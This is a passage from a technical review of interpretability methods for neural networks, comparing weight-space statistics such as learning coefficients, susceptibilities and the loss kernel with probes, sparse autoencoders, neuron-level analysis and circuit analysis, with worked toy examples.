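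Checking that the loss has settled, as is usual for a sampler, would not necessarily detect drift. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* also rejects settings if the loss has large spikes or is strongly autocorrelated, or if independent chains level off at different values. A chain can still pass all of these checks after settling in a place where the model makes different predictions. Langevin dynamics can also approximate the right distribution for a very long time before diverging, as *Safe, Scalable, and Accurate Bayes Posterior Sampling* (2026) shows in a simple statistical model. The paper notes that convergence is not automatically guaranteed without a Metropolis step, which accepts or rejects each proposed move. Ji and colleagues used such a step for their estimates at the final checkpoint.

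The strength of the pull, γ, also matters in other studies. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* varied only the sampler settings on one trained model, and the estimated λ changed steadily with the logarithm of γ. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the pull was so much stronger than the model's very small curvature that the estimate could not distinguish a regular minimum from a singular one. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) used γ = 50,000 on a 9-billion-weight reward model, which scores other models' answers. That is 500 times the value in the standard settings that Ji and colleagues tried, though a suitable γ depends on the model and the step size.

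Researchers have proposed several remedies. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) narrows down the settings on deep linear networks before using them elsewhere. *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) combines estimates at several temperatures and corrects for their curvature. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) avoids long chains by estimating the local volume from a few samples, using the divergence from the trained model's predictions. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) uses the variance of the loss, so it does not need a baseline loss at the trained weights. That estimate still depends on the localization scale, and it is nonzero even for a sloping linear loss.

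### Where the names of the variables came from

Ji and colleagues could not have learned what the components compute from better sampling, because the formula for q contains only eigenvalues. Two heads with the same eigenvalues get the same count, even if one tracks the type of a bracket and the other tracks its position. They knew to look for a stack because the task has a known algorithm, and they found the stack directions by fitting the activations to the correct stack contents at each position. They then needed ablations to show that the model uses these directions, since a probe can read the nesting depth from the activations even before training.

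To connect the two kinds of measurement directly, Ji and colleagues took eight weight settings from the posterior of a late head that reads the required bracket type, and recorded how each one changed the head's output. They then inserted only part of that change into the original model. The part along the three directions that distinguish the four closing brackets produced 67% as much divergence as the whole change, while the parts in random 94-dimensional subspaces produced 3% to 4%. On this task, random changes to the head's weights therefore affect the predictions mainly through the bracket type. On natural text, the same three directions produced only 5%. The researchers had to supply these directions themselves, from the output weights of the four closing-bracket tokens.

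## Posterior statistics measured input by input

Ji and colleagues' count of constrained directions, like λ, is based on the loss averaged over all inputs, so it doesn't show which inputs a component affects. Researchers can keep that information by computing a separate number for each component on each input. They can then read the inputs with the highest and lowest numbers to see what those inputs have in common.

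### Susceptibilities

For a language model, an input is a context x together with the token y that follows it, and its loss is ℓ_xy = −log p(y | x, w). Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, define the per-token susceptibility of a component C as

χ = −Cov[φ_C, ℓ_xy − L].

Here φ_C is the rise in the average loss L when only the weights of C move, and the covariance is taken over the localized posterior. The refined learning coefficient of C is nβ times the average of φ_C, so χ measures how that coefficient responds to the data. Suppose the token gets a small extra share h of the data. This multiplies the probability of each weight setting by exp(−nβh(ℓ_xy − L)), up to a constant, so settings where the token's loss is high relative to L become less probable. If φ_C tends to be high at those settings, the average of φ_C falls. To first order, that average changes by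 −nβh · Cov[φ_C, ℓ_xy − L], which is nβh times χ.

A small example has two components, P and Q, and three equally common tokens. The sampler visits only two settings of each component, the trained one and a displaced one, equally often. The covariance of two quantities is then the product of their changes between the two settings, divided by four.

| | Repeated name | Closing bracket | Ordinary word | Average |
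|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in loss when P moves | +0.6 | 0 | 0 | +0.2 |
| Change in loss when Q moves | −0.3 | +0.9 | 0 | +0.2 |
| Susceptibility of P | −0.020 | +0.010 | +0.010 | 0 |
| Susceptibility of Q | +0.025 | −0.035 | +0.010 | 0 |

For P and the repeated name, L rises by 0.2 and ℓ_xy − L by 0.4, so χ = −(0.2 × 0.4)/4 = −0.020. P and Q have equal refined coefficients because both raise the average loss by the same amount, but their susceptibilities show that P matters most for the repeated name and Q for the bracket.

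Baker and colleagues interpret a negative value as a sign that the component helps predict the token, which they call expression, and a positive value as a sign that it works against the token, which they call suppression. The example shows that a positive value can also occur without suppression. Q works against the repeated name, since moving Q away from its trained setting improves that prediction. The ordinary word also has positive susceptibilities, but only because neither component affects it and predictions of the average token get worse.

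Susceptibilities can distinguish networks that λ cannot, such as the AND and OR networks with one hidden unit. If we move only the weights into the hidden unit by small amounts, the AND network's loss changes only on the input (true, true). Its susceptibility is −3V/16 for that input and +V/16 for the other three, where V is the variance of the loss on (true, true). In the OR network the input with −3V/16 is (false, false). A researcher who kept the four numbers attached to their inputs would therefore know when each unit is active. (This calculation follows from the definition and does not come from a published paper.)

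### The induction circuit in a small transformer

Baker and colleagues computed susceptibilities for the two-layer language model in which Wang and colleagues had followed individual attention heads. They drew 20,000 tokens from each of their text collections and built a response matrix for each layer, with a row for every token and a column for each of the eight heads. They put the columns on a common scale and applied principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of heads that explain the most variation among tokens.

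The first principal component is nearly the same for all heads and accounts for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. It separates tokens that end words from tokens that start them. Part of this uniformity may come from the estimator, which averages ℓ_xy − L once while only the head's weights vary and once while all the weights vary. The second average is the same for every head, so it would add a shared pattern over tokens to all the columns. This explanation is inferred from the formula, and Baker and colleagues did not test it.

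The second component accounts for only 1.8% of the variance in the first layer and 0.4% in the second, but it separates the induction circuit from the other heads. Its loadings are positive for the five heads that form the circuit (two induction heads, two previous-token heads and the current-token head) and negative for the other eleven. The tokens at its negative end are mostly part of induction patterns, in which an uncommon pair of tokens appears for the second time, and those at its positive end are mostly word endings.

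The split is unlikely to be luck. The second component is orthogonal to a nearly uniform one, so it must have both positive and negative loadings. That leaves 127 ways to divide eight heads in two, and random signs would reproduce the known division in both layers about once in 16,000 tries. Baker and colleagues also found the split in all four networks they trained from different random seeds. The third component, which involves closing brackets, matched earlier findings less closely. Wang and colleagues had linked three of its five positive heads to bracket matching.

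Wang and colleagues had already identified the circuit's heads, and Baker and colleagues chose the six token categories, including induction patterns, before they looked at the components. Without these head and token labels, the second component would be a contrast between five heads and eleven others, plus a list of tokens for someone to interpret.

Baker and colleagues also report that a token's susceptibility is almost uncorrelated with how much its loss changes when they ablate the head. They reasonably take this as a sign that susceptibilities contain new information, but it also means that "this head expresses the pattern" does not imply that the model would predict the pattern worse without the head. Whether a head counts as expressing or suppressing a pattern also depends on how the columns are scaled. According to *Patterning*, the unscaled susceptibilities for induction patterns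 are positive for every head and differ only in size across heads.

### Speeding up and preventing the circuit

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet used the second component to design an experiment, following the same approach as in their work on the bracket task. They scored the training tokens along this component and trained new networks in which a token's score determined its weight in the loss. Tokens scoring below −2 had a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4, depending on the setting. Tokens scoring above 0 kept a weight of 1, and the weight changed gradually in between. They trained four networks with each setting.

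To see whether the circuit formed, they used two standard scores that depend on attention alone. The prefix-matching score measures how strongly a head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, as an induction head should. The previous-token score measures attention to the token immediately before. With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With weights of 2 and 4, the heads formed earlier than usual and had higher prefix-matching scores. Normally trained networks had one or sometimes two induction heads, while those with a weight of 4 often had three.

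Because the attention scores do not depend on posterior sampling, this is good independent evidence that the second component had picked out the tokens from which the circuit develops. It is weaker evidence that susceptibilities are needed to find them. A network that is not rewarded for predicting repeated sequences is unlikely to learn to copy, so a simple rule that marked repeated pairs of tokens might have worked as well, but none of the four settings used one. Removing these tokens also altered the susceptibilities for numbers, word endings and opening brackets, so the change was not perfectly targeted.

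### 510 clusters in Pythia-14M

The two-layer model contained only a handful of recognizable patterns. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) looked for many more in Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights. They took 60,000 tokens in context from each of 13 collections, including legal opinions, emails and computer code. For each of the 780,000 tokens, they computed 32 susceptibilities, one for each component of the model.

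The researchers subtracted the average of each token's 32 numbers, which removes the pattern that all components share, and linked every token to its 45 nearest neighbours. They then searched for clusters of tokens with many links among themselves and few to other tokens, and found 510. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 proposed a description of each cluster, and the researchers reviewed the descriptions. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that fitted more than 90% of their tokens.

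Some clusters group different tokens that have the same role, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject. Others separate different uses of the same token. An asterisk that means multiplication falls in different clusters from one that marks emphasis, and an opening parenthesis after a function name is separate from one that begins a list item such as "(a)". Gordon and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of parenthesis involve different computational mechanisms. The clusters show that the components respond to the two kinds in different proportions, but the same mechanism could respond differently to different kinds of text.

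Gordon and colleagues also tested whether these results depend on the loss or whether any random disturbance of the weights would produce them. They repeated the analysis with nβ = 0, which removes the loss from the posterior and leaves only Gaussian noise around the trained weights.

| | Posterior samples | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clusters | 510 | 288 |
| Average cluster size | 976 | 567 |
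| Average entropy of the tokens in a cluster | 1.23 | 0.94 |
| Variance in the first principal component | 71% | 87% |

With Gaussian noise, opening and closing quotation marks no longer separated, and the cluster for the start of an HTML tag disappeared. The loss therefore affects the clustering, which was not obvious after Ji and colleagues had found chains that barely responded to it. But plain noise still produced more than half as many clusters as sampling with the loss. The comparison also changes two things at once, because without the loss the sampler can move to weights where the model works badly. A better control would be Gaussian noise that raised the loss by the same amount as the posterior samples.

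### What counts as a match with a sparse autoencoder

Gordon and colleagues report that 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%) match a feature of a sparse autoencoder. No autoencoders were available for Pythia-14M, so they used ones others had trained on three layers of Pythia-70M, with 32,768 features each. For each cluster they took up to 30 tokens with about 60 tokens of surrounding text. A feature passes on one of these tokens if its activation there is at least 0.1 and in the top tenth of its activations in that stretch of text. The feature matches the cluster if it passes on at least 80% of the tokens.

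They also ran each matching feature on tokens from 20 other clusters, and it usually passed on less than 5% of those tokens. For example, one feature passed on 90% of the tokens in a cluster of "True" and "False" answers to mathematics problems, and on 0.2% of the tokens from other clusters. This baseline shows that the features are specific to their clusters, but it does not measure how often a group of tokens would match some feature by chance.

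We can estimate that rate for tokens with nothing in common. A feature passes on an unrelated token about one time in ten at most, so the probability that it passes on 24 out of 30 is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹. Even with 98,304 features to choose from, a match would almost never happen. So 50.8% is far above chance for unrelated tokens, but beating that is too easy a test because the clusters are far from random groups. Their average entropy of 1.23 means that a typical cluster is about as varied as a mixture of two or three equally common tokens. Many autoencoder features also respond to particular tokens. Gordon and colleagues list the same feature as a match for three different clusters of the word "and", which suggests that it detects the word and ignores whatever distinguishes the clusters.

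A more demanding comparison would form groups without using susceptibilities, such as all the commas that follow a number, and count how many match. Gordon and colleagues give no such figure in their account of the comparison. If these simple groups also matched half of the time, the agreement between the two methods would show only that both detect which token is present. Gordon and colleagues warn against reading too much into the match rate for a different reason, which is that several features usually fire on one token while each token belongs to a single cluster.

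### Comparing inputs directly

Susceptibilities pair an input with a component. The loss kernel leaves components out and pairs inputs with one another. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, define it as

K(z, z′) = Cov[ℓ(z), ℓ(z′)],

where all the weights vary over the localized posterior. A high value means that the same weight changes tend to harm or help both predictions. If two tasks depend on entirely separate weights, the covariance between them should be zero.

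Adam and colleagues tested this on a two-layer transformer that had learned both addition and division modulo 97. The kernel separated the two kinds of problem, with covariances near zero between them, and put divisions of zero, which always give zero, in a small cluster of their own. The two tasks used different input tokens, so some of the weights were separate by design. Adam and colleagues acknowledge they don't know whether the rest of the network handles the tasks separately. In an image classifier, Inception-v1, the kernel grouped 10,000 photographs broadly according to a standard hierarchy of nouns, with animals apart from objects and dogs apart from birds. In an untrained network, it did not group them this way.

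The kernel is closely related to the Bayesian influence function, which Kreer and colleagues introduced to trace predictions back to training data. Increasing the weight of a training example z changes the average loss on a test example z′ in proportion to −K(z, z′). A training example with a large positive covariance therefore helps the test prediction, and one with a negative covariance harms it.

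### Correcting a reward model

*Patterning in Practice* applies these covariances to a reward model with nine billion weights, their largest practical use so far. Reward models learn from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other, and they often learn to favour long or heavily formatted answers regardless of quality. The benchmark has an Easy part, where the correct answer is the longer or more formatted one, and a Hard part, where the wrong answer is longer or more formatted.

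The researchers estimated how giving more weight to each of 74,508 training pairs would change the loss on each part of the benchmark. They then solved for the training-pair weights that should raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss, and retrained the model with them. Hard accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, while Easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. Overall accuracy hardly changed, and accuracy on a second benchmark fell by 1.4 percentage points. Reweighting by length alone did much worse.

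A serious side effect appeared on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. Accuracy on these questions fell from 96% to 52% on the Easy part and rose from 75% to 89% on the Hard part, so the model had switched from preferring longer answers to preferring shorter ones. The researchers traced much of this to 2,112 training pairs in which people had preferred a full answer to a short refusal. Restoring the normal weight of these pairs recovered about two thirds of the lost Easy accuracy. A more detailed target with 15 benchmark losses also avoided most of the damage, but it gained less on the Hard part and lost 4.3 points on the second benchmark.

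A strength of the method is that it can trace a fault to particular training pairs. But φ is a benchmark loss here, not the contribution of a component, so the study shows how training data affect the model's judgements but nothing specific about its internals. The weights also raised Hard accuracy on smaller and larger models of the same family, by 16.0 and 13.6 points respectively, but by only 2.8 points on a model from another family. *Patterning in Practice* reasonably concludes that the weights reflect something about the data and not just about the model that produced them.

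### Patterns in the text and patterns in the network

The same question arises for the clusters in Pythia-14M. Gordon and colleagues prove that a token's vector of susceptibilities can be written as

χ_xy = Σ s_αβ(xy) · χ_αβ − constant.

The indices α and β run over statistical patterns in contexts and in the tokens that follow them. The coefficient s_αβ(xy) measures how strongly these patterns account for this token in this context, and it depends only on the text. The vector χ_αβ describes how the network's components respond to the patterns.

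If two tokens follow their contexts for similar reasons, their coefficients are similar, and their vectors will be close together in any network whose responses are not too large. A network that responded to each pattern with an arbitrary combination of components would still produce clusters. Patterns the network has not learned have responses near zero, so they barely affect the vectors. A cluster is therefore evidence that the network has learned a regularity of the text, but that regularity may be the only reason the tokens are grouped together.

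Two further results fit this account. Gordon and colleagues measured the same tokens in larger models, with up to 1.4 billion weights, and the clusters from Pythia-14M remained fairly well separated even though those models have different components. When Wang and Murfet replaced about half of the closing braces in the training text with runs of up to 50, a map of the new network's susceptibilities on that text had an extra branch, in which tokens were ordered by how many delimiters came before them.

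People also have to decide which parts of the data to look at. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* studies a transformer that learned to generate grids in which a connected path of occupied squares runs from bottom to top. The plain susceptibility to the density of occupied squares mainly showed how well the network had adjusted to the range of densities in its training data. It gave information about paths only after the researchers used their knowledge of what a path is to restrict the loss to squares that had to be occupied for one to exist. It then suggested that low densities make paths easier to learn, and retraining confirmed this.

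Even a complete set of susceptibilities can leave the content of a hidden layer undetermined. Take the linear network that copies two inputs through two hidden units, with its many solutions W₂W₁ = I. The loss on an input x is |Gx|², where G = W₂W₁ − I. Once the data outweigh the pull toward the trained weights, the four entries of G vary independently and by the same amount at every solution, whether one moves the first layer, the second or both. A short calculation then gives

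χ = (2 − |x|²)/(nβ)² and K(x, x′) = (x · x′)²/(nβ)²

for either layer of any solution. (This result, too, follows from the definitions and is not from a published paper.) The loss kernel between the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) is therefore always zero, so by this measure the network treats them as unrelated. In one of the solutions described earlier their hidden states are indeed at right angles, but in the other they are about six degrees apart. Recording the two hidden states would reveal the difference immediately.

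## What probes, sparse dictionaries and circuit analysis add, and where they fail

Researchers can learn things from recorded activations that they cannot learn from posterior statistics. For example, a probe can distinguish the two linear networks that discard an irrelevant input at different layers, although their loss geometry is the same. But researchers still have to work out what the activations represent and whether the network uses them. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) divides the methods for doing this into those that only observe a network and those that change something inside it. Probes and sparse autoencoders belong to the first group, and ablation and activation patching belong to the second.

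### What a probe can read

A probe with enough parameters can learn a task by itself, almost regardless of what the network has learned. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check called a control task. For a probe that predicts each word's part of speech, the control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears, and trains a probe of the same kind to predict these labels. The network was not trained on them, so the probe can succeed only by memorizing which word has which label. A probe that scored 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels would be much weaker evidence about the network than one that scored 95% and 60%.

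Control tasks don't detect information that even an untrained network would pass on from its input. Ji and colleagues found that a linear probe on the second layer of an untrained Pythia-1B accounted for 86% of the variation in nesting depth (R² = 0.864). For the distance to the most recent unclosed bracket, R² was only 0.034 before training and rose to 0.684 with training.

The difference probably arises because depth is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones, while the distance to the last unclosed bracket depends on the order of the brackets. An untrained attention head attends almost evenly to all earlier positions, so its output is close to an average of the tokens. This average reflects how many brackets of each kind there were but loses their order. Someone who had probed only the trained model could have attributed both results to training.

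*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes a similar comparison. Probes classified texts correctly 94% of the time from a trained model's activations and 84% of the time from an untrained model's. Any claim that a model has learned to represent something therefore needs an untrained network as a baseline.

### Removing what the probe found

Causal probing tests whether the network uses the information. The researcher takes the directions that the probe reads, removes them from the hidden states and checks whether the network's behaviour changes. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors along those directions, the new hidden state is

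h′ = h − UUᵀh.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, applied this to small transformers that had learned to close brackets of 20 types. Each had two layers with one attention head per layer. Linear probes predicted depth fairly well (a correlation of 0.67 with the true value) and distance within the nesting structure less well (0.35). Removing the depth direction had almost no effect on accuracy. The table compares the effect of removing distance directions from a 64-dimensional hidden state with the effect of removing the same number of random directions.

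| Directions removed | Change in accuracy, probe's directions | Change in accuracy, random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | −0.197 |
| 8 | −0.015 | −0.485 |
| 32 | −0.458 | −0.751 |

The directions the probe found mattered less than random ones. The network depended on attention from each closing bracket to the opening bracket it must match. In versions of the task with more bracket types or deeper nesting, blocking this one connection lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for blocking a random connection.

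These networks may still use depth and distance. Sharma and colleagues fitted the probes to the output of the last layer, after the attention head has already selected an opening bracket. When they removed the same directions from the vectors that the head compares, attention to the right bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89, and they conclude that attention probably uses this information. But they report no comparison with random directions for this test, so part of the fall may come from removing so much of a small vector.

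*Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2026) found the opposite in related networks. These networks predicted strings that a machine can check by counting, and removing the probe's depth direction lowered their accuracy to nearly 0%. The difference in tasks may explain the disagreement. Depth alone determines whether a closing bracket is legal when there is only one type of bracket, but with 20 types the network also has to know which type comes next, which it can't get from depth. Researchers therefore have to repeat the causal test for each network and task.

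### Features that change with the random seed

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder learns its own list of directions, which researchers then describe from the inputs that activate them. No weight-space statistic in the earlier sections provides such a list. But the autoencoder is a second network, and the directions it learns depend partly on its own random starting weights.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on one MLP of the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

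The features that fail to reappear are not all noise. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They counted a feature as reappearing if another autoencoder had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders, but most features reappeared either in nearly all of them or in nearly none. (The dictionaries of Paulo and Belrose were eight times as large and came from a different model, so the 30% and 75% are not directly comparable.)

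Deleting the stable features harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than deleting four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features were also more superficial. Their automatic descriptions mentioned substrings 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

Although the unstable features differed from seed to seed, together they covered much the same part of the activation space. A small example shows how this can happen. In four dimensions, one autoencoder might learn the four coordinate axes, while another learns

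(½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½).

Every vector in the second set has a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5 with every axis, so no feature counts as reappearing under the 0.7 rule, even though both sets span the same four dimensions. The two sets are related like the hidden layers of two linear networks that differ by an invertible matrix Q. In such a case, the network determines the subspace, but the individual features depend partly on the autoencoder.

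Gerasimov and colleagues made autoencoder features more reproducible by pooling features from many seeds and starting a new autoencoder from those that recurred most often. The new autoencoder reconstructed the activations nearly as well as an ordinary one, but the method doesn't test whether the model uses the features.

### Untrained networks and random features

Gerasimov and colleagues also mention earlier work in which autoencoders trained on randomly initialized transformers still received plausible automatic explanations. So a readable feature doesn't show that the transformer learned it in training. *SAEBench* reports that tests based on known labels are better at distinguishing trained models from untrained ones. On most of these tests, autoencoders trained on the finished Pythia-1B scored much higher than those trained on an untrained version.

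A harder test compares trained autoencoders with partly random ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses three of these partly random baselines for Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about two billion weights. One keeps the feature directions at their random starting values, another keeps them close to those values, and the third freezes the weights that determine which inputs activate each feature. Training can still change the rest of each autoencoder.

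| Test | Baselines | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of automatic explanations | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Reading concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing facts through the features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These results show that the tests barely distinguish learned features from constrained ones. They are weaker evidence against the features themselves, because the second baseline is less random than it sounds. It allows each direction to move until its cosine with its starting value is 0.8. That leaves plenty of room to learn, since a direction s can become 0.8s + 0.6t, where t is any direction perpendicular to s, and the result has a cosine of 0.6 with t.

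Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on synthetic activations whose true features they knew. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each activation combined about 20 of them, and some were much more common than others. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active on each input, recovered 43% of the true features, and the other three types recovered only 7–9%, mostly the most common ones. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while another type recovered 3 out of 3,200. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations well whether it has found almost all of the true features or almost none.

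The same uncertainty applies when researchers use autoencoder features to check a weight-space method. About half of the susceptibility clusters in Pythia-14M matched a feature, but a different seed or type of autoencoder would have produced a different set of features to compare them with.

### Are single neurons cleaner than expected?

Researchers turned to autoencoders because single neurons seemed too hard to interpret. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, since many neurons respond to several unrelated things. For example, a well-known neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

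Several groups challenged this view in 2026. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as autoencoder features do, and used these neurons to trace circuits. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimated that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and another 7% have two related jobs. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

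Cammarata attributes most of the apparent confusion to neurons whose functions expand during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined unrelated things. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure is weak because it depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single function.

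In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates each neuron and what it contributes. An MLP neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector to the model's running state, so it can respond to unrelated inputs and still have a consistent effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of what activates this neuron doesn't mention the name. In Shone and Dunlap's sample, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of cases.

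These findings remove one source of error, because neurons are already part of the network and no second model has to be trained to find them. But neurons still give an incomplete account of the computation. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of them represent related concepts. It also reports that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

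Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied a model with 35 billion weights that sends each token through a few selected groups of neurons. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in those groups raised the loss by only 2.9%. Their descriptions of neurons were also 95% accurate at separating passages that a neuron responds to from random text. But they accept that some neurons have unrelated roles.

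inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needs for each token falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rises about twentyfold. Each neuron may be easy to describe while the list of neurons behind one prediction keeps getting longer.

### Two readings of one small network

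Circuit analysis does more than describe units, because interventions can show that the network uses a component. The result depends on the value that replaces the component's output, as it did in Pythia-1B. Ji and colleagues add that it also depends on how one groups components and measures the effect. Redundancy can also hide a component's role. Sharma and colleagues trained four small transformers to make verbs agree with their subjects. In three of them, blocking a single connection in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance, but in the fourth, they had to block the connection in both layers to get the same result.

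Even when an intervention shows that a unit matters, someone has to decide what the unit represents. Consider a network that computes XOR from inputs a and b, each 0 or 1, with an output above ½ counting as true. (The example is not from a published paper.)

| a, b | h₁ = ReLU(a + b) | h₂ = ReLU(a + b − ½) | Output 3h₁ − 4h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1½ | 0 |

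XOR is true when OR is true and AND is false. If we count h₁ as "on" from 1 upwards and h₂ as "on" only at 1½, then h₁ represents OR and h₂ represents AND. But we could also count h₁ as on only at 2 and h₂ as on from ½ upwards, and then h₁ represents AND and h₂ represents OR. Both readings fit every activation and give the right answer for every input.

An interchange intervention can distinguish the two readings. We run the network on the inputs 0 and 1, but give h₁ the value it has when both inputs are 1, which is 2. The output becomes 3·2 − 4·½ = 4, which still counts as true. This fits the first reading, under which the swap should change nothing because OR is true in both cases. Under the second reading, the answer should become false, because the swap turns AND on and leaves OR on. The first reading passes every possible swap of this kind, but the second fails, and observation alone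 could not have rejected it.

### When every explanation can be listed

In larger networks, many explanations may remain consistent with the results of interventions. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues studied networks so small that a computer could list the possible explanations and test them. They compared two approaches. The first is to find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour when the rest of the network is removed, then interpret its units as logic gates. The second is to start with an algorithm and search for groups of units that match the algorithm's variables under interchange interventions.

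Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes XOR perfectly. The first approach found 85 circuits that worked without error. They had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total. For the second approach, Méloux and colleagues tested only two algorithms, although they counted 56 XOR formulas of the permitted depth. Both matched the network perfectly, in 159 different ways. The causal test that settled the case of h₁ and h₂ could not show which of the two algorithms this network ran.

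As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and a set of units, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

These totals overstate the variety, because two circuits count separately even if one only adds a harmless connection, and the same algorithm counts again if it matches different units. They also miss some circuits, because the larger searches covered only those that left out more than 30% of the network. The central finding doesn't depend on the totals, since two algorithms passed the same test in one network.

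It is unclear how far this applies to large models. Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 circuits that reproduced the work of its last few layers. But when they trained small networks to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell with each added gate until there were four. A language model performs many tasks with the same weights, which might also reduce the number of explanations, but nobody can list them all for a model of that size to check.

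### Stricter criteria and causal abstraction

One response is that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts what the network will do and allows people to control it. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute in which critics showed that an intervention can activate normally dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. Defenders of the method replied that its explanations were still useful for prediction and control. This position is reasonable for someone who wants to steer a model, but anyone who takes it gives up the claim to know which algorithm the network runs.

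People who want that knowledge need stricter tests. Preferring the circuit with the fewest parts did not single out one explanation in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues look instead to causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model is a valid summary of a more detailed one. It requires every intervention on the algorithm to have the same result as the corresponding intervention on the network. Interchange interventions already use this idea, but the full theory also requires the algorithm to account for all of the network's states. Anyone who leaves out a component has to show by intervention that it makes no difference.

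These conditions would rule out explanations that ignore active parts of a network, but they wouldn't determine which level of description to use. In the two-unit network, we could say that h₁ and h₂ each count the true inputs, and that the answer is true when the first count is at least 1 and the second is below 2. This account also passes every swap. It uses different variables from the OR and AND account, but the two are compatible because OR and AND merge some of the counts. The clock and pizza algorithms raised a similar question about which differences matter.

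Méloux and colleagues also suggest testing an explanation in several ways at once, as cognitive neuroscientists do. They leave open whether a unique explanation is achievable, and note that classical mechanics has two formulations that posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions.

### Errors that the two kinds of method do not share

Activation methods therefore cannot serve as ground truth for weight-space statistics. If a learning coefficient suggests that a component is important and an ablation suggests that it isn't, either could be misleading, though they tend to mislead for different reasons. Estimating λ doesn't require choosing a variable, training a second model or deciding what should replace a missing activation. Ji and colleagues consider not needing a replacement an advantage of measuring geometry. But activations can be recorded almost exactly, without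 a sampler that might drift away from the trained weights or a localization strength to set.

Both kinds of method depend on the inputs the researcher chooses, and both can miss redundant components when the researcher tests one component at a time.

Two of the earlier toy networks show that ablation and the learning coefficient λ can each detect some things the other misses. In the copying network, ablation distinguishes the two solutions even though they have the same λ. In the network with two redundant weights, the joint learning coefficient reveals that the output depends on the pair, which ablating one weight at a time misses.

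## Which claims about internal states need which evidence

Whether ablation or the learning coefficient λ is better evidence depends on the claim. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims into the three levels of Judea Pearl's hierarchy, listed here from lowest to highest. Associational claims concern things that occur together. Interventional claims concern the average effect of changing one of them. Counterfactual claims concern what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence at one level does not support a claim at a higher level.

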